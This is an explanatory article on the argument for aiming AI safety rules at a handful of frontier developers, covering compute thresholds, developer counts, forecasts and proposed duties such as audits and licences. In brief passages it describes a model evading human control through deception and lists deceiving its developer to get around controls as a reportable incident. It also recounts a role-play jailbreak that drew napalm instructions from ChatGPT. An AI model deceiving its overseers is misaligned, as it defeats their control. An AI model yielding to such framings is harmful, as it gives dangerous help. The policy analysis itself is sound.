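# The few-actors argument for targeting AI regulation at frontier developers

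## What is the argument for regulating only a few AI developers?

Proponents of the few-actors argument hold that the most serious new dangers from AI come from the most capable models, and that only a handful of rich companies can build those models. They conclude that a government can impose demanding safety duties on those companies, at low cost, and leave everyone else alone. The argument took shape in 2023, in the months after OpenAI's ChatGPT brought language models to a mass public, and governments took it up quickly. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, listed US Executive Order 14110 (which President Trump later revoked), the EU AI Act and a draft Chinese law as measures that apply extra scrutiny to models based on the amount of computation used to train them.

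### Basic concepts

A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The usual example is a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT. It first learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing and code, and ends up able to answer questions, translate and write software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, uses the near-synonym "general-purpose AI". A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one. The long tail is the many smaller developers, modifiers and users of AI whom frontier rules exempt.

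To train an AI model, a computer makes a prediction, measures the error, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers, often many billions of them, that hold what the model has learned) to reduce the error, repeating this an enormous number of times. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Belfield puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 × 10^21 FLOP and that of GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25, a ten-thousandfold increase. Laws that set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which duties begin, typically put it at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. The higher figure is about five times GPT-4's training compute.

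Developers continue to improve a model after its first large training run. In post-training, they train it further, for instance by fine-tuning it on examples of a particular task or by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. They can also use more inference compute, the computing power needed to run a trained model, so that it works through intermediate steps before it answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from these two sources and less from making models bigger. That complicates any rule based on the size of a model's first training run.

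Access matters as much as size. Some developers keep a model on their own servers and let customers send it requests. Others release an open-weight model by publishing its trained parameters, or weights, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. The developer cannot recall an open-weight model, and other people can remove its safeguards fairly easily and run it unmonitored.

AI can cause harm through misuse or misalignment. Misuse is harm that a person does deliberately with an AI system, such as getting help with a pathogen or a cyberattack. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims or takes actions that neither its developer nor its user intended. The extreme case is loss of control, where systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The danger from misuse depends heavily on who can get hold of a model, while the danger from misalignment depends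 more on how people build the model and what they let it do. Much of the dispute over the few-actors argument stems from this difference. Both can lead to catastrophic risk, the risk of mass casualties or very large damage. Recent US bills set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

### The premises

Proponents seldom set the argument out in full. Reconstructed, it has five premises:

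1. The gravest new risks come from the most capable models.
2. Only a few companies can build those models.
3. Those companies are identifiable, rich and within legal reach.
4. Legal duties on those companies would reduce the risk.
5. Compliance would cost little beside what the companies already spend, and the law can exempt the long tail.

The first two premises are empirical, and in principle one could settle them by tracing where harm comes from and counting who can train which models. Premise 3 is partly empirical, since wealth and visibility are facts about companies, but legal reach depends on jurisdiction. A national law binds a foreign developer only so far as that developer has offices, customers or suppliers the state can act on. Premise 4 raises the legal question of whether a legislature can write and enforce the duty, and the empirical question of whether anyone is safer when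 a company obeys it. The cost in premise 5 is also an empirical matter, but the exemption depends on how the law is drafted.

The argument has two gaps between its premises. First, premise 1 is about models and premise 2 is about companies, so the argument assumes that a model's risks stay with the company that developed it. If a thief copies the model, a rival reproduces it, or the developer publishes it, the risk is no longer confined to the few companies that could have built it first. Second, "most capable" can mean the best models at a given time or models above some fixed level of danger. Almost by definition, only a few companies can hold the lead at one time, but the number of developers who can reach a fixed level tends to grow as techniques improve and the same result gets cheaper.

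### Origins in 2023

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, put most of these premises to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. He proposed a US or global agency that would license the most powerful systems (PBS, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2023). According to the rush transcript in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), he told senators that "the regulatory pressure should be on us, it should be on Google" and on the few other developers in the lead. He did not want to slow down startups, independent researchers or open-source projects with a burden that a company like his could handle but a smaller one could not. He thought the easiest threshold to set would be an amount of compute, which regulators could change as algorithms became more efficient. He would have preferred a threshold based on capabilities, and when pressed he gave two examples: a model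 that can manipulate people's beliefs, and one that can help create novel biological agents. He also saw a benefit in having few developers at the leading edge, because there are fewer to watch closely.

Altman asked for leniency towards small developers, but in the same answer he conceded that "you can still cause great harm with a smaller model". He was one of the first prominent advocates of premise 1, and this remark qualifies it.

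Six days later he and two colleagues published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which extends the idea to future systems far beyond human skill. Any effort above a capability or compute threshold would eventually answer to an international authority with powers to inspect, require audits and restrict deployment. Below the threshold, companies and open-source projects would face no licences or audits of this kind. Altman and his colleagues also argued that nobody could easily stop superintelligence, because the cost of building it falls each year and the number of actors building it is rising rapidly. Those trends also mean that premise 2 will hold only for a limited time.

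Altman was recommending rules for his own company and its closest rivals. Another witness, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, warned that this risked regulatory capture, in which burdensome rules keep out "the little players" and otherwise achieve nothing. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed more fundamentally. She wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that this could work, because the same general tool can write a joke or produce an election fraud.

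### Why aim at developers rather than users

Montgomery's position is the natural alternative, and the small number of developers does not by itself refute it. A legislature might have few developers to deal with and still do better to police what people do with AI. The fullest answer came that July in a white paper by 24 authors from universities, think tanks and industry, some of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, defined frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They gave four examples of such capabilities:

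- letting a non-expert design and synthesise new biological or chemical weapons;
- producing and spreading highly persuasive, individually tailored disinformation with little instruction;
- offensive cyber capabilities on an unprecedented scale;
- evading human control through deception.

The definition says "could" because the rules were meant to apply before anyone knew whether a given model had dangerous capabilities. In mid-2023 the white paper's authors did not think that any released model had yet shown them, but the paper suggested that regulators assume the next generation might. It also acknowledged that the definition was too imprecise for a statute. Some of its authors would have preferred to define the frontier as development that advances general capability, so that regulators would not have to judge danger in advance. The meaning of "most capable" was therefore ambiguous from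 the start, even among people who agreed on the policy.

Their case for intervening early rests on three problems. The first, the unexpected capabilities problem, is that nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. Overall performance improves fairly smoothly as developers add compute and data, but particular skills, from modular arithmetic to answering questions in Persian, have sometimes appeared suddenly (other researchers dispute how to interpret those results). People also keep discovering abilities long after a model's release. Anderljung and Korinek (2024), in a later article also titled *Frontier AI Regulation*, note that researchers had wide access to GPT-3 for nine months before anyone discovered how much it helped to ask the model to think step by step. A regulator who watches only hospitals, power grids and police forces could therefore miss a dangerous ability,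 because it may turn up with a user nobody had thought to supervise.

The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably keep a released model from causing harm. They have no dependable way to specify what a model should do and ensure that it does so. They train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find "jailbreaks", wordings that get around the refusals. In April 2023, one user got instructions for making napalm from ChatGPT by asking it to play a late grandmother telling a bedtime story. Harm may also depend on facts the developer never sees, such as whether persuasive copy is meant for a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign.

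The final problem is proliferation. Anderljung and colleagues list three ways capabilities spread, which are open release, reproduction by others and theft. They found that other developers commonly matched or improved on newly announced results within one to two years. After Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its language model LLaMA in February 2023, copies appeared on several public websites within a week. A Stanford team then spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, although later work suggests that such imitations fall short of the original. Once criminals or hostile governments have a dangerous capability, a regulator cannot control how they use it.

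If these problems are real, safety duties have to begin while a model is still in development, and only the developer can carry them out. That would be true however many developers there were, but having only a few limits the overall burden of intervening early. In a summary of the white paper, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager expected frontier models to cost upwards of hundreds of millions of dollars in compute. They inferred that the rules would probably reach only a "handful of well-resourced companies" and place few or no burdens on other developers. Their cost forecast has held up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

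A compute threshold was the obvious way to turn this argument into law. Anderljung and colleagues discuss 10^26 FLOP as one option, without definitely recommending it. A threshold fits premises 3 and 5, because developers can tell before training whether the rule will apply, and because compute is expensive enough that anyone who crosses the threshold can probably afford to comply. But the same amount of compute produces more capable models every year, so models below a fixed threshold become increasingly likely to be dangerous. Whether a law should target models or the companies behind them is a separate question.

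In a paper dated September 2024 that appeared online in July 2025, the Cambridge researcher Belfield proposes domestic rules indexed to compute and describes the burden on industry as "targeted and low". He argues that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and that each does so once or twice a year. Regulators could therefore focus on 5 to 10 of the biggest companies in the world, whose ability to undergo scrutiny grows with their resources. Compliance, he argues, would be a small fraction of the cost of development, which he expected to reach billions and then tens of billions of dollars per run. That could be true even if compliance turned out to be quite expensive in absolute terms.

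Belfield also explains most clearly why such developers would be easy to detect. He says that frontier training needs vast data centres, a lot of electricity and a steady supply of advanced chips, and that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies in the world. By comparison, he counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the goods that nuclear export controls cover.

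### What the proponents concede

The proliferation problem supports early intervention, but it also weakens the link between risk and a small number of developers. Anderljung and colleagues put the cost of training a leading model in 2023 at tens of millions of dollars and the cost of running one at vastly less, and they conclude that far more actors have the means to misuse such a model than to create it. Premise 2 therefore applies only to building models. A regulator can still use the developer as a checkpoint against misuse, but only while the weights remain secret, the safeguards hold and nobody else reproduces the model. This makes the argument weaker than the slogan about a handful of companies suggests, although a checkpoint that holds for a year or two gives other people time to prepare defences. Anderljung and colleagues want such defences alongside the rules for developers, such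 as DNA synthesis companies screening the orders they receive.

The definition also leaves out narrow models, even dangerous ones. In one experiment the white paper describes, researchers used a drug-discovery system to search for toxic molecules, and it identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Such a system is not a foundation model, so the frontier rules would not cover it. The white paper argues that people who build a model to find poisons intend the harm or can foresee it, so existing law can deal with them, or a more targeted law can where existing law falls short. This seems fair, but it means that premise 1 covers only the risks of general-purpose AI, not every catastrophe in which an AI system might play a part.

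The argument therefore depends on the cost of reaching dangerous capabilities staying high. Anderljung and colleagues write that if millions of actors could build such models, regulators might do better to focus on how people use them and on defending against dangerous uses. Anderljung and Korinek say much the same about a future in which smaller, perhaps open-source, models come to dominate. They also worry that burdens on the leaders could leave the market in even fewer hands, and they recommend subsidies for smaller players and the use of antitrust powers. Belfield writes that the proposal would become "much less motivating" if more compute stopped yielding better models, if better algorithms sharply cut the compute required, or if developers learned to spread training across many sites. The policy's proponents have thus named conditions under which it should change, and one can check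 these against what has happened since.

### An illustrative formula

A simple product makes it easier to see how much hangs on each premise:

**risk reduction = share of risk covered × effectiveness of the duties**

The share of risk covered is the fraction of expected catastrophic harm that comes from developers a law covers. Effectiveness is the fraction of that harm that the law's duties prevent. Premises 1 to 3 concern the share of risk covered, premise 4 concerns effectiveness, and premise 5 concerns the burden the law imposes. The numbers that follow are illustrations, not estimates.

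If the duties remove 30% of the risk from the developers they cover, and those developers account for 90% of all the risk, the law removes 27% of the total (0.9 × 0.3). If they account for only 40%, the same law removes 12%. Removing 27% would then require duties that are about 68% effective, which would be hard for any inspectorate to achieve, and even perfect duties could remove no more than 40%. A low share therefore defeats the claim that the other developers can safely be ignored, but not the case for regulating the few, since removing 12% of a catastrophic risk may still be well worthwhile if the law costs little.

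The share can differ by type of harm. Suppose half of the expected harm comes from misalignment, with a share of 0.9, and half from misuse, with a share of 0.4. If effectiveness is 0.3 for both, the law reduces total expected harm by 19.5%, and more than two thirds of that reduction is in harm from misalignment. Two people could therefore accept every number here and still value the same law very differently, if one worries mainly about loss of control and the other about terrorists.

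The formula also treats the risk outside the law as fixed. Strict duties might push some development to exempt companies or other countries, which would raise the uncovered risk and make the true reduction smaller than the product. Or the covered companies might develop safety methods that everyone else copies, which would make the reduction larger.

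## How many developers can build the most capable models?

Current counts range from five companies to about a dozen, depending on whether they include only the companies at the leading edge today or every company that has ever passed a fixed amount of training compute. On either count, premise 2 of the few-actors argument (that only a few companies can build the most capable models) is true for now. It will probably remain true for the leading edge, but forecasts suggest that dozens of developers will pass today's fixed thresholds within a few years.

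### Companies at the leading edge

The shortest list ranks developers by computing power. Epoch AI (2026), a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, began its survey of compute use with the five largest US developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, which other lists call xAI. In principle, it would also count companies with less compute but competitive models as frontier developers, such as the leading Chinese labs.

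Lists based on capability are slightly longer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) named frontier models from eight developers as of March 2025. These were the same five US companies plus Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent in China. In spring 2026 the US think tank Third Way named seven, the same five plus DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. Together the two lists contain nine companies, and they differ only in which foreign ones they include. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* refers to six leading AI firms in China, and counting all of them would bring the total to 12.

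*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025) estimates that five to ten US firms produce frontier systems. The lower figure matches the five companies on every list. Microsoft and Amazon also have labs that work on large foundation models, though according to Epoch AI these appear much less advanced than Google's or Meta's. Adding those two and the chipmaker Nvidia, which has trained its own large model, would bring the US total to eight. Belfield gave the same range for the whole world, which looks a little low if all the leading Chinese firms count.

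### Developers above a fixed threshold

A count based on training compute gives a different set of companies. Epoch AI looked for every publicly disclosed model trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, about half the compute of GPT-4. It reviewed the releases of companies known to have enough hardware, then searched benchmark leaderboards, including Chinese ones, for unfamiliar models that scored as well as the weakest models known to have passed the threshold.

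By mid-2025 they had found 33 models from 12 developers. Seven are American (Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI), three are Chinese (ByteDance, Huawei and Z.ai), one is French (Mistral) and one is Saudi (Aramco). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic accounted for 19 of the 33 models. Only two models were above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, a figure that Epoch labels speculative.

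Half of the 12 developers above 10^25 FLOP appear on neither of the two capability lists. The California report lists Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent as frontier developers, but none of them has a model among the 33 above that threshold. Alibaba's entry in the report, QwQ-32B, has 32 billion parameters, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion. The number of developers at the frontier can therefore be higher or lower than the number above a compute threshold.

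The count of 12 could also easily be off by a few, because many developers do not publish their training compute. Epoch usually inferred missing figures from benchmark scores. When its researchers tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. They listed another 22 models that are probably below 10^25 FLOP but might not be. Aramco and Huawei are among the 12 because of estimates only 10% above the threshold, and Inflection reported a figure exactly at the threshold.

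### The cost of entry

Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that producing a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The final training run is only part of what a leading developer has to pay for. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and the other half to serve its products. In 2024, most of its research and development compute went to experiments rather than the training runs that produced its released models, and a newcomer would also have to pay for experiments that fail.

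Spending on compute has grown quickly. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These sums include the cost of serving customers, so they overstate what it takes to develop a model. But paying customers also help fund research, and a newcomer would not have them.

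Epoch estimates how much computing power each of the five US developers used at the end of 2025, in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
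| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Amazon and Anthropic's data centre at New Carlisle has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and cost about $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. Belfield thought a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP might be possible by 2030. He estimated it would require hundreds of billions of dollars of cumulative investment and concluded that no academic group, open-source group or start-up could raise that much.

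The barrier may be lower than these figures suggest, for two reasons. First, developers can rent hardware instead of buying it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and Epoch AI found in May 2026 that a lot of the world's AI compute goes to users other than the top labs. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world total at the end of 2025. A rich newcomer could compete by signing contracts with them, and Microsoft and Amazon already have the chips. Second, it seems to cost much less to follow the leading developers closely than to lead. The six leading Chinese companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, yet some of them still produce models that appear on lists of frontier models.

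Crossing a legal compute threshold is cheaper still. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25. One can estimate the hardware needed for 10^26 FLOP from the assumptions in Epoch's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second. If a developer achieves 40% of that (the middle of Epoch's range) over a 100-day run, each chip performs about 3.4 × 10^21 operations, so the run needs about 29,000 chips. At $24,000 to $48,000 per chip, including servers and networking, the chips would cost $0.7 billion to $1.4 billion to buy, and less to rent for one run. OpenAI was using more than 50 times as many chips at the end of 2025.

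### Why a fixed threshold catches more developers each year

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. If a legislature set its threshold at the size of the largest training run and growth continued at that rate, the largest run would be 5 times the threshold after one year and 25 times after two. The law would then cover a developer that used only 4% as much compute as the leader. With fourfold or sixfold annual growth, the largest run would be 16 or 36 times the threshold after two years.

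The historical record fits this example well. Grok-3, released in February 2025, used about 22 times as much compute as GPT-4, released in March 2023.

Most of this growth comes from bigger budgets. In Epoch's data, investment in the hardware for the largest training run has roughly tripled each year. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown by only about 30% a year, and training runs have become somewhat longer. The cost of a fixed number of operations therefore falls by about a quarter each year. Cheaper chips help smaller companies reach a threshold, but more companies cross it mainly because they are willing to spend more.

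An older threshold, 10^23 FLOP, was near the frontier in 2017, but within eight years it no longer covered only a small group. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) counted two models above it in 2017, five by 2020, 32 by 2022 and 127 by 2024, plus 94 more that had probably passed it. By May 2025 the total was at least 324.

### A forecast of model numbers to 2030

In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast how many models will exceed various training compute thresholds. It first projected the largest training run in each year by multiplying expected hardware investment, computing power per dollar and the length of the run. It then compared the compute used by models released since 2010 with the largest run of their time, and found that a few models cluster near the top while many more use much less. Finally, it projected how many notable models developers would release each year, assumed a similar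 distribution of compute, and counted how many would exceed each threshold.

The median scenario continues past trends. In the conservative scenario, investment levels off after companies finish the clusters already under construction. In the aggressive scenario, investment booms and more companies take part.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost of the largest cluster, 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
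| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models in 2030 with over 10% of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The third row gives the number of models in a single year that would be above a moving threshold set at a tenth of the largest run. The last row gives the cumulative number above a fixed threshold, so the two rows are not directly comparable. In the median scenario, the cumulative number rises from about 80 by 2028 to 235 by 2030, or nearly 80 new models a year, compared with 11 for the moving threshold.

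A moving threshold also brings the different counts of developers closer together. In mid-2025, a threshold of a tenth of Grok-3's compute would have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Every model on Epoch AI's list with a numerical estimate above that came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta or xAI, the same five companies as in the ranking by computing power. Some definitions fix the number of frontier models in advance. In its database, for example, Epoch calls a model a frontier model if it was among the top 10 by training compute when released. Under that definition, frontier models are few whatever happens in the industry.

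The forecast counts models, but a regulator also needs to know how many companies it must supervise. The 12 developers on the mid-2025 list had produced an average of 2.75 models each. At that rate, 235 models would mean about 85 developers, which is probably too high because each developer adds models over time. If every developer were as productive as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had been by mid-2025, there would be about 37. These estimates are crude, but both are far above five to ten.

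The forecast is uncertain because the shape of the historical distribution varies so much that using a different year can change the result by up to a factor of two. It also leaves out variants of existing models. For example, it counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3. A law that counted each variant separately would cover more models.

Public evidence neither confirms nor refutes the forecast, which predicted about ten models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. Epoch's mid-2025 list had only two, and its published findings have since added xAI's Grok 4, the largest known run at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the largest runs had grown fivefold a year from Grok-3, there would have been one more than ten times the size of Grok-3 by autumn 2026. Either growth has slowed or companies have kept the size of their largest runs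 private. Secrecy is at least plausible, because leading developers have been publishing fewer training details and OpenAI's total computing power grew about 17-fold in 2024 and 2025.

*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that observers expected tens of models to pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

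The EU also has a wider tier of rules for general-purpose models, whose developers must publish a summary of their training data. The count in the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) suggests that about 59 models were due to have a summary by August 2026, excluding those for which enforcement starts in 2027. This group is small compared with the number of businesses that use AI, but much larger than the handful of companies in the original argument.

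### Leading the field and reaching a dangerous level

The counts above support the claim that few companies can reach the frontier. They are little help in estimating how many can build a dangerously capable model, because nobody has established how much compute such a model needs.

GPT-4 shows how much the number of developers at the frontier can differ from the number able to build a model of a given capability. GPT-4 was at the frontier in March 2023, but by mid-2025 seven other developers (Anthropic, ByteDance, Google, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Z.ai) had trained a model with at least as much compute, and better algorithms meant that a developer could match GPT-4's abilities with less compute. If GPT-4 had been dangerous, a regulator that supervised only the few companies at the frontier in 2025 would have missed some of the companies able to build an equivalent.

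How much this matters depends on how capable a model must be to cause a catastrophe. If it must be well beyond today's best models, frontier companies will build it first, and a government that monitors them will at least see the danger coming. If today's models are already dangerous enough, the developers who can build one outnumber those at the frontier, and their number is growing. The number of people who can run one grows even faster once someone publishes the weights. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model was only six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capabilities.

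## What can be required of a few developers that could not be required of all?

A government can ask thousands of companies to fill in a form, but there are too few specialists to spend weeks on every model those companies build. There are enough to do this for the five to a dozen developers at the frontier, which makes outside audits, licences and orders to halt a model more practical. The lightest duties lawmakers have proposed could apply to far more companies than the frontier laws cover, so the small number of developers matters most for the heaviest duties.

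### Disclosure and incident reporting

A government can learn who the developers are by requiring them to register. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), whose sponsors include Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, went to committee in the US House in July 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). It would require large frontier developers to register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would keep a public list (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*). The EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting its compute threshold. Governments already register millions of ordinary businesses, so they could require registration even if there were many developers. But officials can get to know ten companies well, and Anderljung and colleagues argue that regulators who do not understand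 an industry may target the wrong companies or write rules that backfire.

A safety framework is a company's written account of how it will find and limit catastrophic risks. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a large developer would have to publish one and comply with it. The framework would have to explain:

- which capabilities the developer would treat as dangerous, and how it tests for them;
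- how the results affect its decisions to release a model or use it internally;
- how it uses third parties to check the risks and safeguards;
- how it protects the weights from theft and responds to incidents.

The developer would review the framework every year and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. Ten thousand small developers could copy such a framework from a template, but few would have the staff to carry it out.

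California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first US state law to impose a duty of this kind. It leaves developers largely free to choose their own risk thresholds, so a company can comply by following a weak framework. The FRONTIER Act would limit that freedom by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements.

Model reports accompany each release and describe the model's capabilities, intended uses and risk assessments. The FRONTIER Act would also require a new report when a developer substantially changes how it deploys a model, such as by publishing its weights. Leading developers release few enough models to make this manageable, but it could be unreasonable for the many smaller developers. For example, a Stanford team fine-tuned LLaMA for less than $600, and a report might have cost more than that.

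Incident reports tell the government when something has gone wrong. The FRONTIER Act lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

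A developer can report such events only if it monitors its models closely enough to notice them, and officials need time to investigate each report. The monitoring and the investigations are both realistic when only a few large companies are involved and they run models on their own servers. According to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules*, Democratic committee leaders in the House have asked five frontier companies, few enough to write to individually, to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detection.

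Whistleblower protection could be required of all developers almost as easily as of a few, since a law can forbid any employer from punishing staff who report a danger. It may still be most valuable at frontier companies, where outsiders cannot see how staff use unreleased models. SB 53 includes whistleblower protection. Utah's HB 286, a frontier AI bill that failed in 2026, would have given whistleblowers a right to sue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The summary of the FRONTIER Act does not list any whistleblower protection.

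### Outside audits and tests before release

The FRONTIER Act would create two outside checks. Every large frontier developer would hire an auditor once a year to check whether it had followed its own framework. The very largest developers would also hire an independent verification organisation to judge continually whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. A company that followed a weak framework could pass the yearly audit, but a competent verifier should object to the framework itself.

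Under the FRONTIER Act, safeguards are good enough if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This may be a lenient test. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected loss is $100 million, which the benefits of a commercially successful model could easily exceed. A verifier might weigh deaths or irreversible harm more heavily, but the definition does not require this. The test also depends on probabilities that nobody can yet estimate with much confidence.

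The bill gives verifiers a reason to report problems at the companies that hire them. The Under Secretary would license verifiers and would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified lacked acceptable safeguards. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not act on.

Anderljung and colleagues want auditors to have experience with the most advanced models, enough access to test them under realistic conditions, and enough time and money to be thorough. They warn that a shallow audit can give false assurance. The number of developers matters because thorough audits take so much expert work. If a proper review takes ten specialists three months, each review takes 2.5 person-years. Ten developers releasing two models a year would need 50 full-time specialists. Ten thousand developers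 releasing one model a year would need 25,000. The assumed length of a review is illustrative, but no plausible length would make it possible to review every developer's models.

Governments could also require tests before a model goes on sale. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory testing by the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, and could not deploy a model unless they complied, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee in 2027, wants independent audits before release.

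Anderljung and colleagues suggest how test results could determine what a developer does with a model. If the model was assessed as posing no severe risk, the frontier rules would add no restrictions. If the tests left notable uncertainty about the risk, the developer would limit the transfer of weights to high-risk parties and monitor the model closely, perhaps for 12 months. If some uses were dangerous, it would add safeguards such as identity checks on customers and limits on fine-tuning. If it could not reduce a severe risk with enough confidence, it would keep the model off the market, protect it from theft and consider deleting it.

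### The case for licences

Under the duties described so far, a developer can usually go ahead unless someone intervenes. A licensing requirement makes the developer wait for permission. Anderljung and colleagues compare a deployment licence to the approval of new medicines, which companies can sell only after proper testing.

Regulators could also require a licence to train a frontier model. A thief might steal a dangerous model before its release, and companies often use models internally or test them on a small scale first. Some models may never go on general release, if a developer uses them to produce inventions and sells those instead. In all these cases, a deployment licence would come too late. Precedents for earlier control exist but are less common. Experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate before anyone can test them, and most people who hold certain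 dangerous pathogens must register, pass security checks and submit to inspections.

In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) suggests that a government could also license the hardware. In his example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to deploy it. Licence conditions could include protection against theft, regular evaluations during training, and monitoring after release. Applying these requirements to the whole software industry would be an enormous undertaking, but it is more plausible to apply them only to companies that need tens of thousands of specialised chips for each large training run.

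Anderljung and colleagues argued that licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other regulatory approaches appear inadequate. They thought licensing the AI systems of 2023 could impose burdens disproportionate to the danger. They also warned that premature rules could entrench bad practices or hold back safety research. Because a regulator with too little expertise may come to depend on the companies it supervises, they suggested making officials wait before joining those companies and rotating roles within the agency.

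### The case against licences

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor reject licensing even for advanced models. They argue that the knowledge needed to train such models is already widespread and that the cost of reaching any given capability keeps falling. People with bad intentions would not apply for a licence, and stopping them would require ever more intrusive surveillance. Licensing would also concentrate the industry further. If most products depended on two or three models, a flaw in one would affect a huge number of users at once, and a few companies would decide what everyone's AI tools may discuss. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen the targets that attackers go after.

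A supporter of licensing can reply that the regime only needs to cover the companies that reach a new capability first, which are the easiest to find because of the hardware they use. This reply is sound, but it means that licensing can delay the spread of dangerous capabilities but not prevent it. Going by the lags already described, the delay might be six months to two years.

The objection about concentration is harder to answer. So far, high training costs rather than licences have limited the number of frontier developers, but a licensing requirement could keep that number low after costs fall. Smith acknowledges that excessive or overbroad rules could lock in the dominance of a few powerful companies. Subsidies would help smaller applicants pay for compliance, but would not stop a regulator from favouring companies it already knows.

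In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023) object more broadly to disclosure, registration and auditing as well as licensing. They argue that these proposals are often poorly matched to the harm they are meant to address, and that goals such as safety, privacy and accuracy can conflict. The government also lacks agreed technical standards, a clear choice of agency, and a way to stop the scope of the rules from growing.

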